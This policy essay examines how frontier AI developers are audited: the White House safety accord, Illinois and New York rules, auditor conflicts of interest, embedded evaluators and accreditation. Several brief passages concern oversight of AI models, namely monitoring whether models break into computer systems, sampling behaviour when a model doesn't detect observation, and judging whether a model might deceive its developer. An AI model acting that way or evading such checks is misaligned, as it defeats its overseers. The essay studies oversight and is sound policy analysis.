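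The accord has four layers. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

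On paper, this covers more of an audit's work than most red-teaming does, because it makes named people responsible for follow-up. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

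The original accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

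The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to object to a weak standard, but could also help write the standards and then judge whether the company met them. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it never receives a report.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both claim to have kept the commitment after assessments of very different quality. The accord also doesn't specify what the auditor may see or require anyone to publish the result.

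| Rule | Legal force | Outside examination | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Binding; audits from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance with Section 10 | The developer |
| **California, SB 53** | Binding since January 2026 | None required | The developer, if it wants one |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Binding from January 2027 | None required | The developer, if it wants one |
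| **EU AI Act** | Binding since August 2025 | Adversarial testing, which may be internal | The developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary | Evaluation by outsiders, with two exceptions | The developer |
| **White House accord** | Voluntary | Assessment of internal controls | The developer |

### When New York City required audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of software that scores or ranks job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

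The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city doesn't require employers to reach that ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

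These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test, and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could therefore be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used a covered tool, to 100%, if only the 18 that published one did. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

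Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law had never applied to it, and publish nothing. The published audits would then make hiring software in general look fairer than it is.

The city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints to enforce it, and received two in the first two years. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know about, so the small number of complaints was weak evidence of compliance. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. When the New York State Comptroller's office examined the same companies for an audit published in December 2025, it found at least 17 possible violations.

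The law also left people unsure who counted as an auditor. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that they disagreed widely on the definition. Auditors also had trouble getting data from the employers and software companies they were supposed to check.

Illinois has avoided the city's main mistake, because a developer can't escape the act by saying that a person makes the final decision. The act's thresholds depend on computing power and revenue. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet them, so the state can notice if one publishes no report. But Illinois has repeated the weaker parts of the city's system. Companies choose their auditors, and nobody has the job of repeating the auditors' work.

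### Payment, choice and goodwill

When a company can replace its auditor, the auditor risks losing next year's fee by being strict. The Illinois rule against linking pay to results doesn't remove this pressure, because the company can still hire someone else after the audit. An auditor that also sells advice to the company risks losing that income too.

The Transparency Coalition says auditors stake their reputations on their work, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after fraud came to light at its client, the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

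A company can get a favourable report even if the auditor is honest. It could ask five firms how they would test its controls, then hire the one with the narrowest plan. The report might be accurate, but readers wouldn't know that the company had turned down four broader plans. Requiring a company to disclose which auditors it approached, and why it rejected the others, would make this harder to hide.

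Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs them to provide models and information, and it has acknowledged holding back some criticism to protect those relationships. A company can stop inviting an unpaid evaluator, so laws that guarantee access matter for the independence of unpaid evaluators too.

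There are also too few qualified people. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. By this standard, the auditor of a frontier developer would need specialists in training, security, biology and many other fields, and the developers are trying to hire many of the same people. The six companies in the White House accord set their deadlines only four weeks before their auditors were due to be in place.

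A shortage of auditors reduces the independence of audits as well as their quality. If only three organisations can audit a frontier model, a regulator will hesitate to disqualify one, and most candidates will already have worked for the company or a competitor. Companies could partly ease the shortage by lending staff to audits of other developers, but then competitors would see each other's secrets and might judge each other leniently.

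### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI models' abilities have been growing too fast for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026). He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies permanently so that outsiders could confirm that a slowdown was real. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would go ahead with this itself.

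Permanent access would solve several problems with short assessments. An evaluator present all year could follow up a strange result, notice a change between releases and learn which employees to ask. Chiodo also wants evaluators to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, which is easier from inside. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI lab Transluce, is less convinced by random samples because they don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

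Chiodo's main objection is that evaluators who have a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Capture usually means that overseers come to serve the interests of the people they oversee. This can happen without bribery if evaluators start to see problems the way the engineers do.

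Both also distrust Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact some material. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game". That goes too far, since some details would help an attacker. A better test is whether anyone outside the company can overrule a redaction.

Other industries have found ways to limit capture without giving up permanent access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants full-time, but it employs them itself and normally moves them within seven years. Anthropic's evaluators could rotate in the same way, and an outside body could employ them and decide when they leave. Anthropic would still have to agree to this unless a law required it.

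Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should supervise itself at all. Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown could help it keep that lead. This gives outsiders a reason to check the proposal's terms carefully, but it doesn't make the evaluators less useful. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps.

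### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators who want to talk to staff need them to feel safe doing so. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

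Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company has to be able to discipline someone who reveals secrets carelessly, even to an outside evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who don't know what they're allowed to share may tell evaluators as little as possible. A written list of what staff may tell a named evaluator, agreed before the assessment starts, would protect both the company and its employees.

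The Illinois act stops developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to state or federal authorities, to their managers, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. The act doesn't list outside auditors among these recipients. Legislators could add them, so that employees could answer auditors' questions without first working out whether their answers were protected.

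### The government as tester

Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they examine, but they can have other conflicts of interest. The US testing centre, CAISI, is supposed to look for faults in American models, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre, dropping the word "safety". The department's announcement also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

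In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominates. The measurements may be sound, but a government that celebrates such a result has less reason to publicise an equally serious flaw in an American model. Readers would have more confidence in the comparison if someone without a stake in the result repeated the tests.

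CAISI has also found faults in American products, including ChatGPT Agent. The conflict of interest affects what the centre chooses to test, what it publishes, and what happens when a finding is inconvenient for the government, but it doesn't mean that the technical staff do poor work. Because American developers take part voluntarily, CAISI depends on their goodwill, much as METR does.

A testing centre would be better protected if a law fixed its budget for several years, gave its director a set term and required it to publish its methods, though it could withhold dangerous details. Without such protection, a new government could change the centre's priorities as quickly as Lutnick did.

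### Would accreditation help?

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent checks on the quality of their work. Accreditation is one way to provide these. An accreditation body examines an audit firm's staff and procedures to confirm that the firm is competent to do a particular kind of audit. Customers who can't judge an auditor can then at least exclude firms with no relevant expertise.

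The article discloses that Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. If accreditation became compulsory, firms like Schellman would gain customers and lose unaccredited competitors. Desai is still right that the accord doesn't define independence, which anyone can check by reading it. Schellman's financial interest matters more for the proposed solution, because a firm that already holds accreditation has little reason to emphasize the limits of accreditation.

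The biggest limit of accreditation is that it requires an agreed standard, and none yet exists for frontier AI. An accreditor could confirm that a firm keeps good records and manages conflicts of interest, but not that its tests would reveal a model's dangerous abilities. Making accreditation compulsory too soon could also exclude small research groups that understand the models better than large audit firms do. Desai accepts that auditing experience alone isn't enough, and that technical and audit specialists need to work together. A recent joint assessment from the professional body for American accountants and the company AIUC combines the two kinds of expertise, with testers re-examining AI agents every three months.

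The Gujarat experiment gives another reason for caution. The state's pollution auditors already needed official certification and knew how to measure pollution, but they still failed to report most violations because the plants chose and paid them.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Duflo and colleagues tested a reformed system in Gujarat that assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee for each audit. Other inspectors repeated a random selection of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit.

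This experiment is the best evidence for pooled funding and outside appointment, but it has two limits. It changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its repeat checks would also be harder to apply to some AI audits. Inspectors could check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but if two AI auditors disagreed about whether a model might deceive its developer, they would have no instrument to prove who was right. Repeat checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a refusal rate was correct or the sample was random.

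An overseer of auditors could make those checks routine. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of firms that audit public companies and can fine or ban them. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the board. Inspection alone has not made audits reliable, but it exposes failures that might otherwise go unnoticed. The board's staff found serious shortcomings in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better than these figures suggest.

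Even if a pooled fund pays the auditor, the auditor still has a reason to please the company if the company selects it. Having someone else choose the auditor removes that reason, but gives more power to whoever chooses. A government could appoint a lenient auditor for a company it liked and a hostile one for a company it didn't. Random selection from an approved list would reduce both dangers, and each company could reject one name if it gave its reasons, for example that the auditor had recently worked for a competitor.

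Politicians have been reluctant to go this far. Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies for some complex securities, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the financial regulator never adopted the plan.

Illinois could move in this direction with modest changes. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. It could also choose auditors at random from a register like California's and have a second auditor repeat part of each audit. At $1 million an audit, the fee would be at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. It would be harder to find enough qualified auditors than to fund the audits.
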